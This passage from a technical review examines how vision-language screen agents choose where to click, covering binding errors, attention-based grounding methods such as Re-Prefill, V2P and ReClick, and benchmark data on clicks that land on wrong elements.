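The other possibility is that a distractor scores higher than the target, in which case reducing the randomness makes the error more likely. According to the human theories, this could happen if the distractor wrongly acquires one of the target's features, fits a vague description better, or stands out for reasons unrelated to the task. In the wrong clicks that *CONCLICK* examined, attention did not consistently favour the target, so dilution alone probably does not explain all of them.

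The calculation is a simplification because a VLM uses softmax in two ways. At the output, softmax gives the probability of each possible next token, and the software may sample from these probabilities or take the most likely token. Inside the model, softmax only sets the proportions in which attention mixes information, so a weight of 42% on the target means that 58% of the mixture comes from elsewhere. Later layers may still recover the target from the mixture. But if they averaged the positions of a target at 100 and a near-twin at 500, using the weights from the example, the result would be about 290, and a click there might hit neither object.

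### Tests of binding in vision-language models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested whether VLMs have the same difficulties with binding that psychologists had found in people. They tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which are all old models now. In the easy search, the models had to report whether a green circle was present among red circles. In the hard search, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts. A second version used three-dimensional spheres and cubes. Each of the four sets had 1,000 images with 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the images contained the target.

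All the models made no errors in the easy search, however many distractors there were. In the hard search, where guessing would have given 50%, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects rose.

To measure the risk of wrong combinations more directly, Campbell and colleagues had the models describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects. They counted the "feature triplets" in each scene, meaning sets of three objects where one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets.

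The counting results were less clear. Accuracy was high for up to five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was lowest when all the objects had the same colour and shape, and highest when every object was different. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar representations. But illusory conjunctions, in which the model wrongly combines features from different objects, can't explain the low accuracy on identical objects, because swapping their features would change nothing. The model may instead lose track of which objects it has already counted.

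Campbell and colleagues also asked the models to match pairs of shapes by their relations, such as "same shape, different colour", with all the pairs shown either in one image or in separate images. With separate images, GPT-4v's accuracy rose from 85% to 100% at reporting all the objects' features and from 91% to 99% at the matching task. This supports the idea that objects in the same image interfere with each other, although separate images may also have shown each pair in more detail. Interference doesn't explain Gemini's results well, because Gemini reported all the features perfectly even from the single image but matched only 56% of the pairs correctly, and only 60% when they were in separate images.

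Campbell and colleagues explain these errors as a side effect of a useful way of storing information. A model could have a dedicated representation for every combination, such as "red square" and "green circle", but ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 representations. Storing colours and shapes separately needs only 20, and lets the model apply what it learns about red objects to a red triangle it has never seen. But the model then has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. They suspect that training a model on many-object tasks would reduce errors only by making it rely on fixed combinations, which would make it worse at handling new ones.

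Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that VLMs bind features through spatial indices, which are internal markers for a place in the image, whatever object is there. They traced binding errors directly to failures of these markers. The markers work much like deictic pointers, and their failure could well explain why an agent binds a correct description to the wrong object. Whether the same markers determine where an agent clicks is a separate question.

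*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2025, on searches for targets such as a green T among green Ls and red Ts. It attributed the model's binding errors to "attentional interference" between representations that partly overlap. The representation of a green T overlaps with that of a green L, which has the same colour, and with that of a red T, which has the same shape.

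Binding errors thus persisted in at least some VLMs after the 2024 tests, but the result for a small model doesn't show how often the largest models of 2026 make them. One model's difficulty with a task is a poor guide to another's, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 was already almost perfect on the shape-matching task in 2024.

### How far the comparison with human vision goes

In Campbell and colleagues' search tasks, VLMs behaved like people in a hurry. People with enough time usually find the target, but take longer. In Treisman and Gelade's first search experiment, participants missed the green T in only 4.9% of the displays that contained it. Campbell and colleagues couldn't measure comparable response times for the models, so they compared accuracy.

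The resemblance shows that the number of objects alone doesn't explain the models' errors, since the same numbers caused no trouble in the easy search. But it doesn't show that binding was responsible, because the easy search had one kind of distractor and the hard search had two, and Duncan and Humphreys' theory predicts the same result from that difference. Treisman and Gelade had avoided this problem by using the same distractors in both conditions.

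The searches also differed in how much visual detail they required. A model can tell red from green in a coarse image, but needs a finer one to tell an L from a T. Similarly, Wolfe (2021) notes that people's search times can rise with the number of items because of crowding and limits on visual sharpness. A search for a green L among green Ts would help separate the effect of detail from that of combining colour with shape, because it requires the same detail but can be done by shape alone.

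Studies of a model's internal workings provide better evidence about mechanism, but even they don't show that the model works like a brain. Image patches in a VLM compete in the sense that one gains attention weight only if others lose it. But in the monkeys, the competition took about 200 milliseconds as some cells suppressed others, whereas a VLM computes each set of weights in a single step. None of these sets clearly corresponds to the single focus of attention that Treisman and Gelade described.

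Campbell and colleagues asked the models to describe each shape before answering. A person doing this would normally look again at each shape in turn, but a VLM usually writes the whole list from a single set of image tokens, without re-examining the image for each shape it names.

The search tasks also asked only whether a target was present, while an agent that clicks has to choose one position on the screen. A model can wrongly report a green L without mistaking any particular letter for it.

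## How screen agents turn an instruction into a click

A model can correctly report that a green L is present without locating it, but an agent that clicks must choose one place or one element. How it specifies that choice affects which mistakes it can make.

### Four ways to name a target

Most recent models write the target's coordinates as text, such as (412, 87), often on a grid from 0 to 999 that covers the whole screen. This format doesn't tie the coordinates to an element, so a click can land on a distractor, just outside the target, or on empty space.

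Training can also skew a model's click coordinates for reasons unrelated to the screen. In *Decoupling What from Where*, Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026) trained a small model on recordings of Android phones. Typing has no location, but their software stored every typing step as a touch at (0, 0). In the one training run they examined closely, the model's clicks landed on average a tenth of the screen's width to the left of their targets. Across five runs, 26% of clicks landed within a tenth of the screen's size of the target. Removing the typing steps from the training data raised this to 36%.

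An agent can choose a numbered mark instead of outputting screen coordinates. Systems such as Set-of-Mark and OmniParser find the elements on the screen, and software draws a number on each one. The model outputs a number, and the software clicks on the matching element. This removes most near misses, but a wrong number always leads to a click on a real element. If the software fails to mark the target, every available number is wrong.

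An agent can also choose its target without a screenshot. Web pages and many apps keep a structured description of their buttons, links and fields. The model receives this description as text and outputs the identifier of one entry. Entries with the same name, such as the "Delete" buttons in a list of files, are easy to confuse. According to *BAMI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), these descriptions are often missing or don't match what the screen shows.

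The remaining method reads the location from attention. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *V2P*, explain how a system called GUI-Actor does this:

1. The model reads the screenshot and instruction and outputs a special token in place of coordinates.
2. Small networks convert that token and each image patch into lists of numbers of the same length, d.
3. Each patch's score is the dot product of its list with the token's list (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), divided by the square root of d.
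4. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the agent clicks on the patch with the largest weight.

GUI-Actor doesn't have to write coordinates as digits, but it can give the largest weight to an image patch on a distractor or at the very edge of the target.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates as text | Instruction and screenshot | Two numbers | A click beside the target, or far from it |
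| Numbered mark | Instruction and marked screenshot | One number | A different element; no correct option if the target has no mark |
| Page's element list | Instruction and text list | One identifier | An entry with the same name, or one that is not visible |
| Attention (GUI-Actor) | Instruction and screenshot | A weight for every patch | A patch on a distractor or at the target's edge |

### When the model settles on a region

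A model that writes coordinates could in principle choose its target at any point before it finishes writing them. *What Happens Before Decoding?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines when this choice happens in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and repeats the analysis on GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model trained specifically for screens.

During prefill, the model processes the whole input in one pass and stores the results. The input contains general instructions, followed by image patches and then the user's request. During decoding, the model writes the coordinates one token at a time, using the stored results and the tokens already written.

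Lin and colleagues recorded how the most recent token distributed its attention over the image, averaged across all layers. At the end of prefill, this is the last token of the input. They then calculated two quantities:

- **Spread.** They took the average position of the patches, weighted by attention, and called it the centroid. The spread is the sum of each patch's attention weight times its squared distance from the centroid. If attention is split equally between two buttons 400 pixels apart, the centroid lies midway between them and the spread is 200², or 40,000. If all the attention is on one small button, the spread is close to zero.
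- **Distance from the target.** This is the distance from the centroid to the centre of the target, divided by the length of the screen's diagonal.

At the end of prefill, attention was spread widely across several plausible regions. It narrowed sharply at the first decoding step and stayed narrow while the model wrote the rest of the coordinates. Attention also moved closer to the target at that step, for both correct and incorrect clicks. After that, it stayed near the target for correct clicks and much farther away for incorrect ones. Both models showed this pattern on three benchmarks.

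Lin and colleagues conclude that the model selects the target during prefill, and that decoding only refines the position and rarely corrects an early error. They attribute this to the stored results, which the model doesn't recompute as it writes.

The measurements support part of this conclusion. For wrong clicks, attention was already farther off target at the end of prefill, which gave some indication of the outcome. But the clicks were grouped by where they finally landed. A click that started badly and was corrected during decoding would be in the correct group, so the lasting gap in the wrong group can't show how rare such corrections are. A better test would group the screens by where attention pointed at the end of prefill and count how many ended in a correct click.

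Prefill may instead produce a shortlist, from which the model makes its final choice only as decoding begins. Before the first decoding step, attention usually still included the target, even when the model went on to click the wrong place. Attention then narrowed to one region at that step.

### Reading the screen twice

If prefill matters this much, repeating it might help. Lin and colleagues developed a method called Re-Prefill, which needs no further training:

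1. The model reads the input as usual, and the software records how much attention each image patch gets from the last token in every layer.
2. The software keeps the patches that are in the top 20% of attention values in at least a tenth of the layers.
3. The model processes a fresh copy of the input, with results from the first reading placed in front of it. In the first three of the 36 layers, these are the complete results. In the later layers, they are only the selected patches and the user's request.
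4. The model writes the coordinates using both readings.

The researchers tested Re-Prefill on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has large, crowded screenshots of professional software, and on OSWorld-G, which has desktop tasks. They also gave both the original models and the Re-Prefill versions a second pass on an enlarged view of the area around their initial answer.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, before and after | OSWorld-G, before and after |
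|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.8% → 70.1% | 63.0% → 65.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 69.6% → 72.0% | 65.5% → 67.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 78.0% → 80.1% | 67.2% → 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% → 76.8% | 69.0% → 70.1% |

*Click accuracy without and with Re-Prefill.*

Gains were smaller on ScreenSpot-V2 (0.3 to 1.1 points), where the models already scored above 93%, and on UI-Vision (0.4 to 1.3 points). On a version of OSWorld-G with refined annotations, three of the four models gained less than half a point. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B with Re-Prefill took 8.0 seconds per screen, compared with 9.0 and 11.2 seconds for two methods that run the model on several crops of the screenshot.

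The cause of these gains is less certain. Lin and colleagues tried three variations with Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Reusing the first reading's image results without a second reading gave 66.0% accuracy, compared with the original 65.8%. A second reading gave 69.4% when it kept all the patches and 69.1% when it kept random ones. The full method, which chooses patches by attention, reached 70.1%, but this was the best of 20 combinations of settings tried on this benchmark, and the worst scored 69.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from reading the screen again, and choosing patches by attention added about a point at most.

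The order of the input may explain why even random patches worked. In models of this type, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. The image comes before the user's request, so on the first reading the model processes every patch without access to the request. On the second reading, the request is already available. The three variations don't separate this effect from reconsideration of the candidates. Testing a single reading with the request placed before the image would help distinguish the two.

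### A measurement that seems to disagree

Chauhan and Ilyasov also measured attention during grounding, but found little focus on the target at the end of prefill. Their main question was whether it helps to tell a model the type of action, such as a click or a scroll, before it chooses a location. They used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024. For 120 screens, they measured the share of image attention that fell near the target, within a distance of one tenth of the screen's size. If attention were spread evenly, the share would be 2.6%.

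| Token whose attention they measured | What the model writes next | Share of attention near the target |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the input | Opening bracket | About 4% |
| Opening bracket | First digit of the x coordinate | About 4% |
| Last token before the y coordinate | First digit of the y coordinate | 10 to 11% |

The figures are for versions of the model that were told the action type. A version that wasn't told had a figure of 12% at the last of these points.

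In the middle row, surprisingly, attention was no more focused on the target than before, even though the model was about to write the target's horizontal position. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, attention had already narrowed sharply by the first token the model wrote. The two studies' results therefore differ at the start of decoding as well as during prefill.

Chauhan and Ilyasov warn that their measurement comes from one training run and one layer, three-quarters of the way through the network. It also averages over the parallel sets of attention weights in that layer. They gave the model the correct answer as it went along, so it had the true x coordinate before it predicted y. When they let the model use its own x, the share fell only to about 9%. They say their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues, and that attention doesn't show how information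 flows through a model.

The x coordinate could still account for much of the increase. If attention were spread evenly over a vertical band a quarter of the screen wide, centred on the target's x, about 10% of it would fall near the target (2.6% divided by 0.25), even if the model had no information about the target's y coordinate. This can't be the full explanation, because the share fell to 5 or 6% when the researchers gave one version of the model the correct x with the wrong action type. But it makes the rise from 4% to 10% weak evidence that the model chose its target late.

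Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. Lin and colleagues' spread measures how concentrated attention is, wherever it falls. Chauhan and Ilyasov's share counts only attention near the correct target, and their model was often wrong. On these screens, only 26 to 36% of its answers were within a tenth of the screen's size of the target. A model that focused tightly on a distractor would have both a low spread and a low share near the target.

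A model could also select a region during prefill, store that choice in its activations, and attend to the image again only when it needs details for the second coordinate. Low attention at the end of prefill would then not mean that the model had not yet selected a region. Neither study tests this directly, and the difference in model size (two billion versus eight billion parameters) may also matter.

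### Near misses and similar elements

In *BAMI*, Zhang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers by TianXi-Action-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. For each one, they had the model answer again 300 times, with random parts of the screenshot covered each time, and plotted the answers. A tight cluster beside the target suggests that the model identified the target but misplaced the click, while a cluster on another element suggests that it chose the wrong element.

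| Category | Errors | Closest term in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity bias: similar regions or misleading meanings draw the answer away | 27 (54%) | Target selection error |
| Precision bias: the model finds the target but its answer is offset | 10 (20%) | Localization error |
| Knowledge gap: the model does not recognise the target | 7 (14%) | Depends on where the click lands |
| Other | 6 (12%) | |

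On this count, wrong choices were more than twice as common as near misses. But the sample is small, and with 27 cases out of 50, the true share for this model could plausibly be from about 40% to 68%.

Zhang and colleagues trace ambiguity bias to how models learn to write numbers. If the true x coordinate is 789, an answer of 189 has one wrong digit but is 600 units off, while 801 has three wrong digits but is only 12 units off and would probably still hit a reasonably large button. Training rewards each correct digit, so it can favor 189 over 801.

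The example shows a real mismatch between training and clicking, but the researchers argue that it causes the errors without testing this, and it doesn't fit ambiguity bias especially well. A wrong first digit would send the click 600 units to the left regardless of what was there, so it wouldn't explain why wrong clicks land on elements that look like the target or have a related meaning. Competition between similar candidates is a simpler explanation.

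The explanation given for precision bias, that the model writes whole numbers and so can only be so exact, has a similar gap. Rounding might cause an error of a few pixels, but some of the reported errors are tens or even hundreds of pixels.

The remedy has two parts and doesn't require retraining the model that clicks. To reduce near misses, the software crops the screenshot around the model's initial answer, keeping 50 to 70% of it, and the model answers again on the enlarged crop. To reduce wrong choices, the software covers the area the model just picked and prompts the model again, which produces two or three separate candidates. Another model, such as GPT-5, then compares the candidates, each marked with a numbered box, and picks one.

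Covering the earlier answer is necessary because sampling several answers doesn't produce real alternatives. The top token usually scores far above the next one, so repeated answers cluster in the same place. If the model scores a distractor far above the right target, sampling with more randomness is unlikely to find the target.

| Version tested on ScreenSpot-Pro | Click accuracy |
|---|---|
| TianXi-Action-7B alone | 51.9% |
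| With cropping only | 55.2% |
| With candidate selection only | 54.3% |
| With both, GPT-5 selecting | 57.8% |
| With both, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B selecting | 56.2% |

Some other models gained more. OS-Atlas-7B rose from 18.9% to 41.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 40.8% to 51.9%. On the easier ScreenSpot-V2, the same two models gained only 1.0 and 0.1 points.

Wrong choices proved harder to fix than near misses. Ambiguity accounted for 54% of the sampled errors, but candidate selection alone gained 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 for cropping. With the smaller selecting model, adding selection to cropping gained just one more point. The results also don't support the digit explanation. The selecting model's instructions concern what elements do (one rule is to prefer interactive elements to plain text) and never mention distances, so they could help whatever had caused the wrong choice.

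### Strengthening attention to the likely region

The studies so far do not show whether attention affects the click or merely accompanies it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Forward Beats Two*, changed the attention directly. Using Qwen3-VL-4B, they first checked at each layer whether the image region that responded most strongly to the instruction covered the target. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of cases in which it did peaked at 69.0% a little past the middle of the network and fell to 14.0% by the final layer.

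Liu and colleagues infer that the model often finds the right region but loses the evidence before it outputs the coordinates. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the five strongest regions included the target 93.5% of the time, but only 53.1% of clicks were correct. They call this the "Region-to-Point Gap".

Part of that gap is a selection problem, because a model with the target among five candidates still has to pick one. The fall in later layers doesn't prove that the model lost the information, since it may have already copied what it needed from the patches to other tokens and then attended to the patches less. The fall could also help explain Chauhan and Ilyasov's low figures, because they measured a layer three-quarters of the way through a related model and may have missed an earlier peak.

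Liu and colleagues intervened by adding 5.5 to the attention scores, before the softmax, of patches in the region the model itself had favoured, and subtracting 5.5 from the scores of all other patches. This difference of 11 multiplies a boosted patch's weight relative to the others by e^11, or about 60,000. As a control, they gave the same boost to an equal number of patches chosen at random.

Boosting the favoured region improved accuracy on all four benchmarks, by up to 2.2 points. Boosting random patches had little effect and sometimes reduced accuracy, by up to 1.1 points. In two examples, the boost moved the click from a nearby distractor towards the target. These results are better causal evidence than an attention map, because the researchers changed the attention and the clicks changed with it.

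A compact region around a distractor would be a stricter control than the random patches, which are scattered over the screen and don't form a button or an icon. If the click moved to the distractor, that would show that attention can select a target, not just that concentrating it on a sensible area helps. Even pushing attention very strongly towards random patches reduced accuracy only slightly, so the model probably had other ways to get the information it needed.

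Liu and colleagues then built InnerZoom, which keeps the evidence available for longer. It takes up to three regions favoured in layer 19, retrieves finer image details for them, and feeds those details back into four later layers. The system requires training. Compared with a model trained on the same data without the addition, InnerZoom raised accuracy from 34.0% to 40.2% on UI-Vision, from 58.3% to 64.7% on OSWorld-G, and from 62.6% to 66.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Zooming in with a second pass was more accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro, at 67.3%, but less accurate on the other two benchmarks, and it took longer.

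Many of InnerZoom's remaining errors occur in deciding what to click. Some instructions need specialist knowledge of the software, and others partly match several elements. The model also sometimes treats text on the screen as part of the user's request. Finer image detail doesn't help much if it comes from the wrong region.

### Training attention away from distractors

GUI-Actor uses its attention map to choose where to click, so improving the map should directly improve the clicks. Chen and colleagues found that attention leaked into the background. It was also too even across the target, so the peak could drift to an edge. Their method, V2P ("Valley-to-Peak"), adds a training goal for each problem.

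To reduce leakage, V2P penalises attention on every patch that lies fully outside the target. The penalty for patch i is w_i × a_i, where a_i is the patch's attention weight and w_i is a_i multiplied by the target's attention weight. The factor w_i comes from the slope of the softmax and measures how quickly the target loses weight as patch i's score rises.

The penalty is in effect the target's weight times the square of the distractor's weight, so it is largest when the competing weight is concentrated on a single distractor. If the target has a weight of 0.42 and one distractor has 0.38, the penalty is 0.42 × 0.38², or 0.061. If the same 0.38 were spread evenly over 38 background patches, the total penalty would be only 0.0016.

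The formula can give a small penalty even when the model is badly wrong. If the target's weight is 0.02 and the distractor's is 0.90, the penalty is just 0.016, although the error is worse. V2P's other training goal helps because it compares the whole map with an ideal one. The ideal map peaks at the centre of the target and falls away towards the edges, with a wider peak for larger elements. A map with almost no weight on the target matches it poorly.

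Chen and colleagues trained V2P on the same data as GUI-Actor. On ScreenSpot-Pro, their seven-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor. Removing the central peak lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, and then removing the background penalty lowered it by another 3.2. On ScreenSpot-V2, V2P reached 92.4%, barely above the 92.1% that Liu and colleagues list for GUI-Actor. Since click accuracy counts all misses alike, these results don't show how many of the extra correct clicks would otherwise have hit a distractor.

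### What attention maps can show

An attention map depends on which token, layer and sets of weights the researcher chooses. Lin and colleagues averaged all the layers, Chauhan and Ilyasov used one, and Liu and colleagues got 69% from one layer and 14% from another in the same model. Without these details, a claim that a model "looked at" a button means little, and so do *CONCLICK*'s attention-based scores.

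An attention map also doesn't show how the model uses the information. In Chauhan and Ilyasov's tests, a model that wasn't given the action type had about as much attention near the target as one that was (12% and 11%). But only 26% of its answers came close to the target, compared with 36% for the other model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that unrelated regions can also get high attention, and they use their maps only as a rough guide to the candidates.

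GUI-Actor and V2P are partial exceptions. In both, the agent clicks where the final map peaks, so the map shows which patch the agent chose. It doesn't show why, because the choice depends on everything the network computed beforehand.

Interventions such as Liu and colleagues' come closer to establishing a cause, as do robotics experiments that block particular pathways. But even a successful intervention on attention shows only that attention can influence the click. Extra attention might correct a click that failed for another reason, such as a misunderstood instruction. These experiments also require access to a model's internals, so the attention studies used open models with two to eight billion parameters. The much larger commercial models of 2026 may choose targets differently.

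## Which wrong elements screen agents click

The harm from a wrong click depends on what the click hits, while an attention map shows where the model gathered information. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the element error rate in *CONCLICK*, ran ten open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on five sets of screenshots. They recorded where all 161,640 predicted clicks landed.

The five sets cover a wide range of software. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) has 1,581 examples from high-resolution screens of professional programs, where targets are small. *UI-Vision* (Nayak et al.) has 5,479 examples from 83 desktop applications. The second of the four levels in *MMBench-GUI* (2025), which tests whether agents can locate elements, supplied 3,594 examples from computers, phones and websites. Click100K supplied 5,000 examples, and OSWorld-G supplied 510 from desktops.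 The researchers left out the OSWorld-G examples with no valid target.

### What the wrong clicks hit

To sort the misses, the researchers drew a rectangle around each target, three times its width and height. A miss is near if it falls inside the rectangle and far if it falls outside. It also lands on either another element or the background, which gives four classes of error.

| | On another element | On the background |
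|---|---|---|
| Inside the rectangle | Near-element | Near-background |
| Outside the rectangle | Far-element | Far-background |

Clicks on other elements made up about 74% to 88% of all errors, depending on the dataset. Across the 50 combinations of model and dataset, the share ranged from 64% to 95%. Far-element errors were the largest class in every combination.

On a crowded screen, wrong clicks could often hit an element by chance, so the researchers calculated how often a random click outside the target would do so. The median was 23% to 39% across the datasets, compared with 74% to 89% for the models' actual errors.

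Random clicking is a weak comparison, though. A model that aims at the right icon in a toolbar and misses by a few pixels will hit the next icon far more often than a random click would. The misses did crowd around the target, as this ratio shows:

R = (e / a) / ((1 − e) / (1 − a))

Here e is the share of wrong clicks inside the rectangle, and a is the share of the screen it covers. If the rectangle covered 1% of the screen and held 20% of the wrong clicks, R would be (0.20/0.01)/(0.80/0.99), or about 25. The researchers tried four sizes of rectangle with every model and dataset, and R never fell below 2.7.

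Some of the element errors are therefore probably localization errors. Even a far-element error can be a localization error, because the rectangle shrinks with the target. For an icon 16 pixels wide, the rectangle extends only 24 pixels to each side of the centre, so a click 25 pixels to one side counts as far even if it hit the adjacent icon. Comparing the misses with simulated ones at the same distances from the target but in random directions would show how many element errors come from crowded surroundings alone.

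### How reliable the element labels are

The benchmarks mark the target but not the other elements, so the researchers used OmniParser-v2 to find icons and a separate program to find text. If the software detects an element where there is none, a click on the background can be counted as a click on the wrong element. Two annotators inspected 100 screenshots and found that in 87 of them, at most 5% of the detected elements were false. They didn't count elements that the software had missed, which would make some clicks on wrong elements look like clicks on the background. They also reviewed 100 clicks that the software had labelled as hitting something other than the target, and confirmed 92 of them.

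The benchmark's marked target could also be wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, reviewed 500 of the element errors and judged that only the marked target fitted the instruction in 94% of them. In the other 6%, the clicked element may have been acceptable, or neither element fitted.

Mistakes of this size can't explain the gap between the models and random clicking. The definition of an element matters more for judging harm. The software also draws boxes around ordinary text, so a click on a heading counts as an element error even if nothing happens. The element error rate therefore probably overstates how often a wrong click would trigger an action.

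### Different models choose the same distractor

Different models often clicked the same distractor. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more models chose the same distractor. In 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five models got wrong, five or more chose the same one.

Models making independent random errors would rarely choose the same wrong element this often, so something about the screen or the instruction must lead them to particular elements. This fits Duncan and Humphreys' theory, in which the distractor most likely to be selected by mistake is the one that best matches the description. Near misses could also produce some agreement, since a small target has only a few neighbours to hit.

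The models aren't fully independent either. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) traces two of them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, to the same parent model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they may share its mistakes. Whatever the cause, the agreement makes having several models vote on where to click a weaker safeguard, because on some screens the majority would choose the distractor.

### More accurate models can hit more wrong elements

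On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B was about five points more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but its element error rate was also about five points higher. Both rates could be higher because far fewer of GUI-Libra-8B's answers missed every element.

| Model | Correct | Wrong element | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor-7B | 44.1% | 43.8% | 12.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.7% | 33.0% | 17.3% |
| V2P-7B | 52.3% | 41.7% | 6.1% |
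| GUI-Libra-8B | 54.8% | 38.2% | 7.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 55.3% | 35.4% | 9.3% |

*Where clicks landed on ScreenSpot-Pro, as shares of all predictions. The last column is what remains after the other two, and includes answers that contained no usable click.*

The table shows that V2P, Chen and colleagues' method for training attention away from distractors, has an element error rate only about two points lower than GUI-Actor's. Most of V2P's advantage in accuracy corresponds to fewer clicks on the background.

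Accuracy and element error rate are usually more closely related than this. Zhang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two across nine models. It is −1 if the more accurate model always has the lower element error rate and 0 if there is no such tendency. The correlation was −0.88 on MMBench-GUI and −0.82 on OSWorld-G, but only −0.12 on ScreenSpot-Pro. Someone choosing a model for professional software would therefore need to know both its accuracy and its element error rate. If a stray click on the background does nothing but a click on the wrong button deletes a file, UI-TARS-1.5-7B could be the safer choice despite its lower accuracy.

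### Training on distractors that models actually choose

Ordinary click training gives a model the correct coordinates but doesn't specify which elements to avoid. ConClick, the training method in the same study, adds that information. To find distractors, the researchers ran GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B on training screenshots and kept cases where both clicked on the same wrong element. Gemini 3.5 Flash then removed cases where the supposed distractor was a valid answer or the marked target was not a valid answer. This left 4,292 target-distractor pairs, and the researchers added 4,292 ordinary examples.

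The method scores whole regions of the screen using attention. For each image patch i, it first computes

s_i = sum over l and h of α_(l,h) × A_(l,h,i)

where A_(l,h,i) is the attention score, before softmax, from the last token of the input to patch i. The index l is the layer and h is one of the parallel sets of attention weights in that layer. The numbers α_(l,h) set how much each of these sets counts, and the model learns them during training. The method uses six layers a little past the middle of the network.

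A region, or box, then gets the score

S(box) = log( (1/N) × sum of exp(s_i) over the N patches in the box )

Dividing by N stops a large box from winning just because it contains more patches. The exponential gives the strongest patches more influence than a simple average would. For example, a box with two patches that score 2 and 0 gets 1.43, while a simple average would give 1.

Training then applies two penalties, known as losses. The listwise loss compares the target with several competitors at once:

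L_list = −log( exp(S_target) / sum of exp(S) over all candidates )

The candidates are the target, the recorded distractor, and up to three other regions that currently score highest. The loss is small when the target takes most of the total. The pairwise loss compares the target with the recorded distractor alone:

L_pair = log( 1 + exp(m + S_distractor − S_target) )

The researchers set the margin m at 0.3. The margin makes training keep pushing the target ahead until it leads by a clear amount. The full selection loss is L_list plus half of L_pair, and it counts at most a tenth as much as the ordinary loss for writing the right coordinates.

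Suppose the target scores 2.0, the distractor 2.4 and three other regions 1.0 each. The target then has 28% of the total, L_list is 1.28, L_pair is 1.10, and the selection loss is 1.83. If training swaps the two top scores, the loss falls to 1.20. It still isn't zero, so training continues to push the scores apart.

These losses act on attention, but the model still writes its click as coordinates, so they can improve the click only if better attention in those layers leads to better coordinates. After training, attention favoured the target more strongly on the examples that the new model had corrected. The researchers looked only at those examples, so this doesn't show whether attention also improved where the click stayed wrong.

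### Comparing several candidate clicks

The same study adds ReClick, a procedure that checks for competing candidates when the agent is in use:

1. The model reads the whole screenshot and predicts a click.
2. The software divides the screen into four overlapping crops, scores them with the region score, and keeps the best two. It also takes a smaller crop around the initial click.
3. It enlarges the three crops to twice their size, and the model predicts one click in each. There are now four candidates.
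4. For each candidate, the software measures how probable the model finds those coordinates in the other views that contain the same place. This is the candidate's cross-view support.
5. It also measures the average distance from each candidate to the others. A shorter distance gives a better score for agreement.
6. It puts the two scores on a common scale, adds them, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

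Scoring a candidate in crops other than the one that produced it makes it less likely that the same mistake will both produce the candidate and raise its score. Agreement between crops is less reliable, because if two crops lead to the same distractor, their agreement favours it.

With ReClick, the trained model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 66.0% to 72.4%. Two other methods that also re-examine enlarged parts of the screen, MVP and ZoomClick, reached 70.0% and 66.9% with the same model. Leaving out parts of ReClick gives a better idea of what helped:

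| Version of ReClick | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.4% |
| Without the agreement score | 72.2% |
| Fixed attention scores used to choose crops, instead of learned ones | 72.2% |
| Without cross-view support | 71.0% |
| Only the crop around the initial click | 66.3% |

Nearly all of the gain depended on enlarging regions away from the initial click. The learned scores and the rule for comparing candidates added little on this benchmark. ReClick also takes more time, because it can have to read the screen up to four times for each click.

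### Where the improvement came from

Qwen3-VL-8B improved on ScreenSpot-Pro by almost 18 points in total, but much of this had nothing to do with distractors.

| Stage | Correct | Wrong element |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 33.8% |
| Ordinary training, random examples | 59.9% | 32.6% |
| Ordinary training, chosen examples | 62.4% | 32.3% |
| Chosen examples and both contrastive losses | 66.0% | 30.3% |
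| The same, with ReClick | 72.4% | 25.9% |

Training added 11.3 points in total. Ordinary training on the same number of random examples accounts for 5.2 of them, choosing the examples instead of sampling at random added 2.5, and the two contrastive losses added 3.6. Either loss alone gave about half of that 3.6.

The 5.2-point gain may not all come from training, because the original model used a different prompt and coordinate system. Lin and colleagues measured 65.8% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark, almost exactly what ConClick reached after training. Differences in set-up can evidently change the score as much as the whole method does. Comparisons between the trained versions are more reliable because those versions share a prompt.

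Training raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 11.3 points but reduced the element error rate by only 3.5 points, so about two-thirds of the improvement corresponds to fewer clicks that hit no element. On OSWorld-G and MMBench-GUI, the drop in element errors accounted for most of the accuracy gain. ReClick reduced the element error rate on ScreenSpot-Pro by another 4.4 points, more than training did.

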